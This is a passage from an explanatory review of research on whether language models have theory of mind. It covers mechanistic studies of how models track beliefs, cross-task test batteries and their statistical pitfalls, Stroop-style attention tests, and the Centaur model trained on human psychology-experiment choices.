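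Probes and steering show that information about beliefs exists and can affect answers, but not how a model computes it. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out much of the procedure, mainly in Llama-3-70B. In a typical story, Bob fills a jar with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the model does roughly the following:

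1. It labels each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind in the story.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the labels of Carla and the cup alongside the label of the drink.
3. When it reads the question, it carries the labels of Carla and the cup to the last token. Attention heads look for a drink stored with the same labels and find "second drink".
4. Other attention heads use the label "second drink" to look back again, and they fetch the word "coffee".

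Prakash and colleagues call each of these look-ups a lookback. Their clearest evidence comes from patching. They wrote another story in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, and copied the activity at its last token into the same place in the original story. When the activity came from late layers, the model answered "tea", because it had already retrieved the word. When it came from earlier layers, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The copied activity must have encoded "first drink", which is beer in the original story.

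The model uses another look-up to account for what the characters can see. If the story says that Bob can observe Carla, the model attaches a label to that sentence and later uses the label to add Carla's actions to what Bob knows. Without such a sentence, the model outputs that Bob's belief about the cup is unknown. Prakash and colleagues could not determine exactly what information this look-up retrieves.

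The characters in these stories never hold false beliefs. Each character fills a different container and nobody changes the contents afterwards, so a character either knows what a container holds or doesn't. The researchers report that the mechanism also works in BigToM, the collection that Noor's story comes from, which does include false beliefs. Even so, most of the procedure keeps track of who did what to which object, and a model would need that for many stories that don't involve beliefs.

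### Beliefs, photographs and Python lists

*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) directly tests whether the mechanism is specific to beliefs, using the false-photograph task that Deborah Zaitchik published in 1990. A photograph can be out of date, like Sally's belief, but it involves no mind. If a network uses the same mechanism for both, that mechanism is not specific to minds.

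The researchers added a version written in Python code that has no people and doesn't describe a situation. The command `b = a.copy()` makes a separate copy of the list `a`, so later changes to `a` don't affect `b`. The command `b = a` makes `b` an alias, a second name for the same list, so later changes to `a` also change `b`.

| Task | The old value remains | The new value applies | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
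| Belief | Alice leaves before Bob moves his food truck | Alice watches Bob move it | Where would Alice go to find the truck? |
| Photograph | Someone photographs the truck before the move | Someone photographs it after the move | Where does the photograph show the truck? |
| Code | `b` is a copy of `a`, then an item in `a` changes | `b` is an alias of `a`, then an item in `a` changes | What is that item in `b`? |

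Sahin and colleagues patched one attention head at a time, mainly in Qwen2.5-14B, which has 1,920 heads. They call a representation "diverged" if it no longer matches the world. To find heads that carry information about whether a representation has diverged, they used pairs of prompts with the same correct answer. For example, in one story Alice misses the truck's move from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane, and in the other she watches it move from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue. She will go to Elm Avenue in both stories.

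Suppose the researchers copy a head's output from the story in which she misses the move into the one in which she sees it. If the head carries the words "Elm Avenue", nothing should change. If it carries the information that Alice's belief is out of date, the model should shift towards Juniper Lane, where the truck used to be in the second story. The patching score measures this shift:

s = [f(p\*, c) − f(p\*, t)] − [f(p, c) − f(p, t)]

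Here p is the original prompt and p\* is the same prompt with the head's output replaced. The correct answer is t, and c is the answer that the hypothesis predicts after patching. The function f gives an answer's logit, which is the model's score for it before the scores are converted to probabilities. In an invented example, patching lowers the logit of Elm Avenue (t) from 6 to 5 and raises that of Juniper Lane (c) from 2 to 4. The score is (4 − 5) − (2 − 6) = 3. The odds of Juniper Lane against Elm Avenue have risen about twentyfold, since e<sup>3</sup> ≈ 20, although Elm Avenue is still more likely.

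Other pairs of prompts kept the character's situation the same and changed the answer, or changed both.

### Detecting divergence and fetching the answer

The heads that responded to changes in divergence were mostly in layers 29 to 35 of 48, and a different set, mostly in layers 36 to 46, responded to changes in the answer. The model seems to establish that Alice's belief has diverged from the world before it retrieves where she will look.

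If these are separate steps, a head's score when both things change should be about the sum of its scores when each changes alone. Across all the heads, the correlation between the sums and the actual scores was 0.98, compared with 0.81 for the divergence scores alone and 0.72 for the answer scores alone. In Google's Gemma-2-27B, the correlation for the sums was 0.99. The sums can track the actual scores this closely and still differ from them in size. For Qwen on the belief task, the best fit gave the divergence scores almost full weight but the answer scores a weight of only 79 per cent.

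Sahin and colleagues then compared the heads' scores in the three tasks. This table gives the correlations for Qwen, with negative scores set to zero.

| Tasks compared | When divergence changes | When the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Belief and photograph | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Belief and code | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Photograph and code | 0.85 | 0.73 |

Mostly the same attention heads detect that Alice's belief is out of date, that a photograph is out of date, and that one list in code is a copy of another. Surprisingly, the heads' scores for beliefs are more similar to their scores for code than to their scores for photographs.

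The same heads could still do different things in different tasks, so the researchers also steered 22 of the divergence heads. They calculated the average difference in each head's activity between prompts with and without divergence, then pushed the head's activity in that direction in another task. On questions about beliefs, directions from photographs moved the logits towards the wrong answer by 23.2, compared with 20.9 for directions from other belief stories and 15.6 for those from code. Assigning the same directions to the wrong heads moved the logits by less than 1.

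The transfer was weaker between some other tasks. On questions about photographs, directions from beliefs had 68 per cent of the effect of directions from photographs, and directions from code had 23 per cent. Each task may therefore add a task-specific part to a shared signal.

To see how this signal affects the answer, the researchers changed it just before most of the retrieval heads and measured which words those heads attended to. When they removed the signal from false-belief stories, the heads attended more to the truck's current location than to its old one, but the model still correctly answered with the old location 94 per cent of the time. Adding the signal to true-belief stories had more effect, reducing accuracy from 93 to 64 per cent. The signal evidently helps direct the retrieval heads, but the answer also depends on other things.

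The word "divergence" may be slightly inaccurate for this signal. In one Python experiment, the researchers asked about changed and unchanged list items. The heads' activity depended on whether the list was a copy, even when the item was the same in both lists. The heads may be marking that the question concerns a separate record, whether or not that record is wrong about the item. That would be useful for beliefs too, since Alice has her own view of the street even when she is right about it.

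### Is this a theory of mind?

Sahin and colleagues conclude that their results favour a general mechanism over both a memorised plot and a mechanism specific to beliefs, but the results don't exclude either alternative. A memorised Sally story would not explain why the same heads work on Python lists, although a very abstract template might. Even if the model has a general mechanism, it could also have a belief-specific one elsewhere.

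*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) provides separate evidence for a general mechanism. Models of about 3 billion weights read texts in which, for example, a flower has one colour in reality and another in a painting, in the past, in a hypothetical situation or in someone's belief. An intervention trained on one kind of context also changed which colour the models reported in the others, so the models did not treat belief as a special case.

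One reading is that the false-belief test never required a theory of mind. To answer, a model has to keep an old version of a fact separate from the current one and choose between them, and it can do the same when the old version is in a photograph instead of a person's belief. Three-year-olds fail both the Sally-Anne and photograph tasks, which had already suggested that the false-belief test makes demands unrelated to minds.

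On the other reading, theory of mind consists partly of general abilities. Anyone who understands false beliefs has to keep another person's version of events separate from their own, and it would be odd to exclude this ability because it is also useful for photographs. A functionalist can say the mechanism is part of theory of mind whenever the model uses it to predict people correctly.

Both readings leave out an earlier step, in which the model must determine which version of events Alice has. Her version depends on what she saw, whereas a photograph's depends only on when it was taken. Sahin and colleagues patched activity at the last token, after the model had processed the whole story, so their experiment does not show how the model gets from "Alice is out of sight" to "her belief is out of date". The visibility look-up that Prakash and colleagues found is a better candidate for a mechanism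 concerned with minds. GPT-4 also often failed at this step when a container was transparent.

Even this step may be general, because cameras also have a line of sight. Researchers could test this with stories in which a security camera records a move or has its view blocked. If the same heads computed both what the camera had recorded and what Alice had seen, the mechanism would apply to access to information in general.

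The results therefore weaken the claim that passing a false-belief story demonstrates a dedicated theory of mind. They also do not support the more specific claim of computation-matching through inverse planning, because none of the mechanisms found so far infers which beliefs would make an action sensible. However, Sahin and colleagues' stories did not require that inference.

### The comparison with the human brain

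In the brain studies that Sahin and colleagues review, two regions are consistently active when people think about mental states: the right temporoparietal junction, above and behind the right ear, and the dorsal medial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. The temporoparietal region responds considerably more to stories about false beliefs than to stories in which a photograph, map or sign is out of date. Its activity also reflects what a person believes, whether or not the belief is true. In Qwen, by contrast, the divergence heads respond to whether a representation is separate from the world, whatever it is about.

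The contrast between brains and networks is real, but it rests on different kinds of evidence. Brain scans show where activity is higher, while patching shows which components change a network's answer. A specialised brain region might also rely on general machinery elsewhere to keep old and new facts separate. Comparing brain activity during belief and photograph stories would not reveal this, because the brain would use that machinery for both.

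In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) applied the brain-imaging method to 11 language models. They gave the models ten stories about false beliefs and ten about false photographs, and selected the 1 per cent of units that best distinguished the two kinds of story. Switching off these units did not lower the models' scores on theory-of-mind tests significantly more than switching off random units. Switching off units selected with arithmetic problems lowered the scores more.

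Ten stories of each kind may have been too few. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) used 1,400 items and 20 models in *On Emergent Social World Models*. Switching off the units they found reduced scores on theory-of-mind tests slightly more than switching off control units did. But it reduced scores on entity tracking (following where objects are) to a similar degree. We would expect this if theory-of-mind tests depend partly on general tracking.

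The best evidence for specialisation in language models comes from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026), which identified the most important neurons for 46 tasks in six models of 24 to 123 billion weights. Tasks from the same domain shared about 13 per cent of these neurons, compared with 3 per cent for tasks from different domains. Disabling neurons for one social task lowered accuracy by 7.9 percentage points on other social tasks and by 2.0 points on language, physical reasoning and formal reasoning (including code).

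Han and colleagues' finding seems to conflict with the overlap between beliefs and code that Sahin and colleagues found in Qwen, but both could be right. Han and colleagues examined neurons, which process information within a token, while Sahin and colleagues examined attention heads, which move it between tokens. Han's example of a social task is also quite different from the Sally-Anne test, because the model has to say what someone would feel after a colleague takes credit for their work or someone helps them with a flat tyre. A model could have specialised neurons for what people feel and general attention heads for keeping versions of events apart. Applying both methods to the same belief, photograph and code prompts would test this.

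The divergence study covers only two models of moderate size, and the researchers compared all three tasks and did the steering only in Qwen. Prakash and colleagues found their look-ups in a model with 405 billion weights, but outside researchers cannot examine the leading commercial models of 2026 in this way. Those models may use other mechanisms, especially if they reason in writing before they answer.

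Sahin and colleagues also used only three very simple plots, each with one change and two possible answers, and asked about only one person's belief. With two possible answers, it is hard to tell whether a signal means "choose the old location" or identifies Alice's version in particular. A story in which Alice and Bob hold different outdated beliefs would distinguish these possibilities, because the model would have to use the right person's old version.

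## Large test batteries and models trained on human choices

A single task, even a well-controlled one, cannot show how general an ability is, so researchers have begun to give many tasks to many models. If two tasks measure the same ability, models that do well on one should do well on the other, which psychologists call convergent evidence. Scores on the two tasks should also correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on tasks that measure something else, which is discriminant evidence.

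Suppose a researcher has two theory-of-mind tasks and two memory tasks. Scores on the theory-of-mind tasks correlate at 0.6, scores on the memory tasks at 0.5, and a theory-of-mind task and a memory task at 0.2 on average. A simple measure of grouping is

δ = average correlation within groups − average correlation between groups,

which is 0.55 − 0.2 = 0.35 here. If every pair of tasks correlated at 0.6, δ would be zero. The theory-of-mind tasks would still converge, but the scores would give no reason to think that they measure anything different from the memory tasks.

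### Theory-of-mind tasks in people

Theory-of-mind tasks often fail this check in people. *Minimal coherence among varied theory of mind measures in childhood and adulthood* reports minimal correlations between varied tasks given to preschoolers, school-age children and adults, at every age. Scores on each task varied widely, so the correlations were not low just because everyone did equally well. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022) cites other human studies with the same result and notes that some of the tasks also fail to predict how people behave in social settings.

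Scores are more consistent across narrower sets of tasks. Children's scores on different false-belief tasks that ask for an explicit answer correlate well, and children tend to start passing these tasks at about the same age. Understanding false beliefs may therefore be a single ability, one of several that are loosely called "theory of mind".

If the models that do best on irony tests are not the ones that do best on false-belief tests, the models may have different strengths, as people do. Such a result would be evidence that theory of mind is not a single ability, but it would not show that models lack something people have.

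### Do the tasks converge in language models?

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave text versions of 13 tasks to 54 open models from 23 families, such as Llama and Qwen. It included three tasks each for working memory, cognitive control and episodic memory, and two each for social reasoning and metacognition (knowing how reliable one's own answers are). One social task used the false-belief and true-belief stories from Strachan and colleagues' study. The other tested reasoning about up to seven levels of nested mental states.

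Models' scores on two tasks from the same group were no more alike than their scores on tasks from different groups. δ was −0.02, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.09 to 0.07. It should have been clearly positive if the five groups corresponded to separate abilities in the models.

The researchers also tried to predict the scores of a family of models they had left out. They first used the family's general level on the other 12 tasks, then added its scores on tasks from the same group. Adding these scores reduced the error by 3 per cent, which was not a reliable improvement. Of the 600,600 ways to divide 13 tasks into groups of these sizes, about 15 per cent did at least as well. In simulations with grouping about as strong as in people, random groupings rarely predicted as well as the real one, so the test could probably have detected grouping of that strength.

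The human comparison uses 345 people who had done five of the tasks. On those tasks, δ was 0.16 for people and −0.02 for the models. The interval for the difference included zero, so the data don't establish that abilities are less separate in models than in people.

These results are even weaker evidence about theory of mind. Only one of the 11 pairs of tasks within groups consists of the two social tasks, and Hou and colleagues do not report its correlation separately. Also, between 16 and 34 of the 54 models answered all 14 main questions on the belief stories correctly, depending on how the researchers presented them, so those models' scores did not vary and could not correlate with their scores on other tasks. This evidence does not settle whether theory-of-mind tasks converge in language models. Settling it would take several social tasks, all hard enough to distinguish between the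 better models.

Tsvilodub and colleagues asked whether models' theory-of-mind scores rise with their scores on pragmatic reasoning, which is working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. General language ability probably improves both scores, which could explain a positive correlation, so their analysis controls for scores on two language tests.

### Why factor analysis can mislead

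Factor analysis identifies a few hidden variables, called factors, that could explain the correlations among many scores. If pupils who are good at algebra also tend to be good at geometry, a factor called mathematical ability might explain both. In language models, the most obvious factor is model size. Hou and colleagues used a related method to find the combination of scores that captured the most variation between models. This combination accounted for 39 per cent of the variation and correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of the number of weights.

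Size can make two unrelated abilities look like one. Suppose that scores on a false-belief test and a spelling test each correlate at 0.8 with size and have nothing else in common. They will then correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The correlation that remains when size is held constant is

(r<sub>12</sub> − r<sub>1s</sub>r<sub>2s</sub>) / √[(1 − r<sub>1s</sub><sup>2</sup>)(1 − r<sub>2s</sub><sup>2</sup>)],

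where r<sub>12</sub> is the correlation between the tests, and r<sub>1s</sub> and r<sub>2s</sub> are their correlations with size. In this example it is zero. Even if the two tests correlated at 0.70, only about 0.17 would remain.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that researchers in several published analyses applied the methods psychologists use for people and extracted "capabilities" that were largely stand-ins for model size. Kearns instead fits a statistical model in which size influences capabilities, and capabilities influence scores with some measurement error. On results from a public leaderboard, the dominant factor disappeared, and the statistical model predicted scores on new benchmarks better than methods based on size and overall performance.

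Controlling for model size can also mislead. If larger models do better on false-belief stories because they have learned to track beliefs, controlling for size removes much of the variation that this ability produces. After Hou and colleagues removed the effect of size from every score, the largest shared dimension still accounted for 27 per cent of the variation, so the tasks have something in common besides the effect of size.

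A separate problem is that factor analysis normally treats each subject as an independent case, but models in one family share a design and much of their training data. If one company trained all its models on large amounts of fiction and computer code, and another used little of either, false-belief scores would correlate with coding scores across the two companies' models. A researcher could mistake this correlation for evidence of a shared ability when it only reflects the difference in training data.

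The number of models therefore exaggerates the amount of evidence. If n models come from families of about m models each, and ρ is the correlation between scores within a family, the sample is worth roughly

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent models. With 54 models in 23 families and an assumed ρ of 0.8, that is about 26. Hou and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole families when they calculate their intervals. This does not solve the whole problem, because different companies also train on much of the same text.

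### The same effect with different errors

Average scores can also hide how a model gets its answers wrong. In the 2-back task, the subject sees a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter two places earlier. People are more likely to say "match" by mistake when the letter appeared recently but not two places earlier. The models showed this effect too, but it may not reflect a human-like memory. They also said "match" for 33 per cent of the other non-matching letters, compared with 7 per cent for people, and the earlier letters stayed in view, so the models did not need to remember them.

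In another task, the models classified strings of letters and then bet one or two sweets on each answer. Of the 54 models, 37 always made the same bet. One of them, Gemma 3 27B, was right 87 per cent of the time but always bet low. When the researchers labelled the bets A and B and then swapped the labels, 30 of the 51 models they retested chose the same letter at least 90 per cent of the time. Most of the constant bets came from a preference for a label, so they were not evidence about the models' confidence.

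The Stroop task shows how hard it can be to diagnose such errors. The subject sees colour words printed in coloured ink, such as "red" in blue, and has to name the ink's colour. Because reading is automatic, people take longer when the word and ink conflict, but they still make few mistakes. Psychologists use the task to measure executive control, the ability to suppress an automatic response in favour of the right one.

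Patel, Wang and Fan (2025), in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, gave language models images of word lists. The journal that published the final version in June 2026 summarised the results in a press release, PNAS Nexus' *AI fails classic attention test*. When every word conflicted with its ink, accuracy fell as the lists grew longer:

| Words in the list | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
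|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | good |
| 10 | 57% | stable |
| 20 | no figure given | stable |
| 40 | 15% | 24% |

In lists that mixed matching and conflicting words, accuracy on the conflicting words fell to nearly zero. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 gave similar results. According to PNAS Nexus, the researchers infer that language models have fundamental limitations compared with biological attention. PsyPost's *Advanced AI models suffer a near total collapse on classic psychology test* also reports the conclusion that current AI lacks the executive control that general intelligence requires.

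A long list adds demands such as keeping one's place, but a model that lost its place would still sometimes name the right colour by chance. Accuracy close to zero suggests that the models were reading the words instead. Poor vision is also an unlikely explanation, because in the researchers' early controls the models could read the words in the same images almost perfectly and could name the colours of rows of Xs. However, accuracy also fell, to about 75 per cent, with office words that name no colour, so part of the difficulty must arise even without two competing colours.

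The wording of the question also matters. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) used 100 images and asked, "What color is the word in this image?" The question could refer to the ink or to the colour that the word names. Most of the models did markedly worse when the two conflicted. The researchers retested one model with a different prompt, which changed the size of the effect but did not eliminate it.

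CogBattery's Stroop task presented a word and a colour label, both as text. When the two conflicted, the models' accuracy fell from 93 to 56 per cent, and they answered with the word itself 38 per cent of the time. People's accuracy in the original task fell from 98 to 93 per cent. But in the nine models with at least 27 billion weights, the effect of conflict was only 4 percentage points larger than in people, and the difference was not reliable.

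Interference from the word therefore seems to be real, but its size depends heavily on the format and the model. The results don't support a limit on transformers in general, since GPT-4o is a transformer and named the ink correctly 91 per cent of the time in short lists. Researchers could test the effect of list length by showing a model the same 40 words in eight images of five. If accuracy returned to about 91 per cent, the problem would be the length of the list and not the conflict alone. They could also look for conflict adaptation, which is doing better on a conflicting item just after another one. *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes this as a signature of control in people. It would be more informative than accuracy because it shows whether a subject adjusts to conflict.

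The word "attention" also causes confusion, because in a transformer it means the mechanism that copies information between tokens. According to the published paper's abstract, reprinted by Neuroscience News, transformers lack an explicit architecture for the executive control of attention found in people. This is true of their design, but a network can learn to do something without having a separate part built for it.

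### Comparing models with people on hundreds of experiments

CogBattery compares errors on 13 classic tasks. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores models on how closely their answers match people's in 258 experiments from 100 papers. The experiments come from more than 30 laboratories and mostly concern commonsense reasoning, including theory of mind, moral judgment and physical reasoning. Many of the questions, such as who is to blame when several people contributed to a bad outcome, have no correct answer.

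Laboratories write their experiments in many programs, so an AI agent converts each one into a common format. A researcher compares the result with the original and sends back corrections until the two match, which takes about an hour on average. The platform can then give the same instructions and questions to models and to new human participants. As a check, Wu and colleagues repeated 15 of the experiments with people.

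The study tested 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026, each ten times on every item. The main score is R², the squared correlation between the models' average answers and people's. To estimate the highest score a model could reasonably reach, the study measured how well the answers of one half of the human participants predict those of the other half.

| Type of experiment | Best model's R² | Agreement between halves of the human sample |
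|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

An R² of 0.59 is a correlation of about 0.77, so even the best models miss much of what is predictable in people's answers. Larger and newer models matched people's answers more closely, but Wu and colleagues found much slower progress than on tests of mathematics and coding. The comparison is rough, because R² and the percentage of correct answers are different scales. A model can also become less human-like by learning to answer correctly a question that people tend to get wrong.

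R² can be high even when a model's answers differ from people's. Suppose people on average assign three characters 20, 40 and 60 points of blame. A model that assigns 60, 70 and 80 gets an R² of 1, although it blames everyone more. So does a model that assigns 60, 40 and 20, because squaring removes the correlation's minus sign. Wu and colleagues also compare the full distribution of answers, which reveals such differences. When they asked a model the same question repeatedly, its answers varied much less than people's, so for this comparison they had the models predict the distribution of people's answers.

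Google DeepMind's framework, by Burnell and colleagues, would compare systems with people on ability instead of similarity. For each of ten faculties, it would show where a system's scores fall within a sample of adults who have finished secondary school. People and systems would get the same instructions and access to tools. The paper includes only invented profiles.

Burnell and colleagues treat social cognition as a composite because it draws on basic faculties such as memory and reasoning. They want several tasks in different formats for each faculty, so that the quirks of one task don't determine the score. This is sensible, but a single score for a faculty is meaningful only if its tasks measure something in common. Theory-of-mind tasks often don't in humans, and Hou and colleagues' task groups had no reliable predictive value in models.

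Ranking a system against people also works poorly when they find a task very easy. If people answer each of 14 belief questions correctly 98.3 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, 79 per cent of them will get all 14 right. A system that makes one mistake would then rank below 79 per cent of people, so the ranking would exaggerate a tiny difference.

### Centaur

Other researchers train a model to make the same choices as people. Marcel Binz and colleagues introduced the best-known example, Centaur, in a 2025 *Nature* paper. They made it by further training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) describes the data and training.

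Binz's team transcribed each experiment by hand into ordinary language. Each text contains one participant's whole session, including the instructions, what the participant saw and what they chose, and can run to about 32,000 tokens. The named categories include decision-making, memory, learning and choices between slot machines, but not social reasoning. Centaur is trained to give a high probability to each choice the participant made.

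The researchers did not change Llama's original weights. They added small sets of new weights, called adapters. If W is one of the original tables of weights, the model uses

W + BA,

where B and A are much narrower tables and only their entries change during training. For example, a table of 1,000 by 1,000 has a million entries. If B is 1,000 by 8 and A is 8 by 1,000, training adjusts only 16,000. Most of what Centaur knows about language and the world therefore comes from Llama.

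Centaur predicted the choices of participants left out of its training data better than existing cognitive models did. It also generalised to familiar tasks with new cover stories, to tasks with a changed structure, and to new domains. Binz and colleagues report that its internal activity became more similar to human brain activity after training. They present Centaur as a candidate for a unified model of human cognition.

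Da Pelo and colleagues accept that Centaur predicts behaviour well but reject the inference that its cognition is therefore human-like. They call this inference the ascription fallacy, which means using the theory that explains a person's behaviour to explain an AI system's similar behaviour. Guest and Martin object to the same kind of inference. Centaur was also trained to match human behaviour, so a close match is weak evidence that it thinks like a person.

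The main experiment used the two-step task, which is supposed to distinguish planning from habit. Other language models, which had not been trained on human choices in the task but could look up information about its structure, predicted people's behaviour about as well as Centaur. Some of the differences were not statistically significant. In a separate analysis of brain scans, models without special training on the task also reached high similarity to human brain activity.

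The result undermines the two-step task as evidence that Centaur's training gave it human-like mechanisms. The task was already a poor choice for this purpose, because agents with fixed habits can look like planners. But a non-significant difference doesn't show that two models are equally good, and this is only one task, whereas Binz and colleagues base their claim on Centaur's performance across many tasks.

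Da Pelo and colleagues propose judging models on a "Minimal Cognitive Grid" with three parts: how closely the model's structure, not only its function, corresponds to the human mind; how many tasks it covers; and how well its performance matches people's. Centaur's strengths are in the last two. Theorists can still use its predictions to find regularities in people's behaviour that a simple theory leaves out, by looking for choices that Centaur predicts and the theory does not.

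Centaur may also succeed by continuing patterns in a participant's earlier choices without using the task instructions. Someone who has picked the left-hand machine ten times will probably pick it again, regardless of the instructions. Researchers can check for this by removing the instructions. If Centaur predicts nearly as well without them, the earlier choices were enough. Researchers can also replace the instructions with an order to choose the first option every time. If Centaur still predicts the usual choices, it is not following the new instructions.

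Changing the instructions is a better test than removing them, because even a person could often work out the task from the record of choices and rewards alone. This holds only if the prompt doesn't also contain earlier choices that contradict the new instructions, since relying on those choices over the instructions would then be reasonable.

Binz and colleagues can cite Centaur's generalisation as evidence that it learned more than surface patterns. Predicting choices under a new cover story is weak evidence, because the sequence of choices and rewards can stay the same when the story changes. Success in a new domain is stronger evidence, but it needs a comparison with the original Llama, which may already have predicted people's behaviour there. CogGym's experiments could provide a further test if researchers excluded those that overlap with Psych-101. A model of human cognition should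 predict both people's judgments about blame and belief and their choices between slot machines, and it should do so better than the Llama model it came from.
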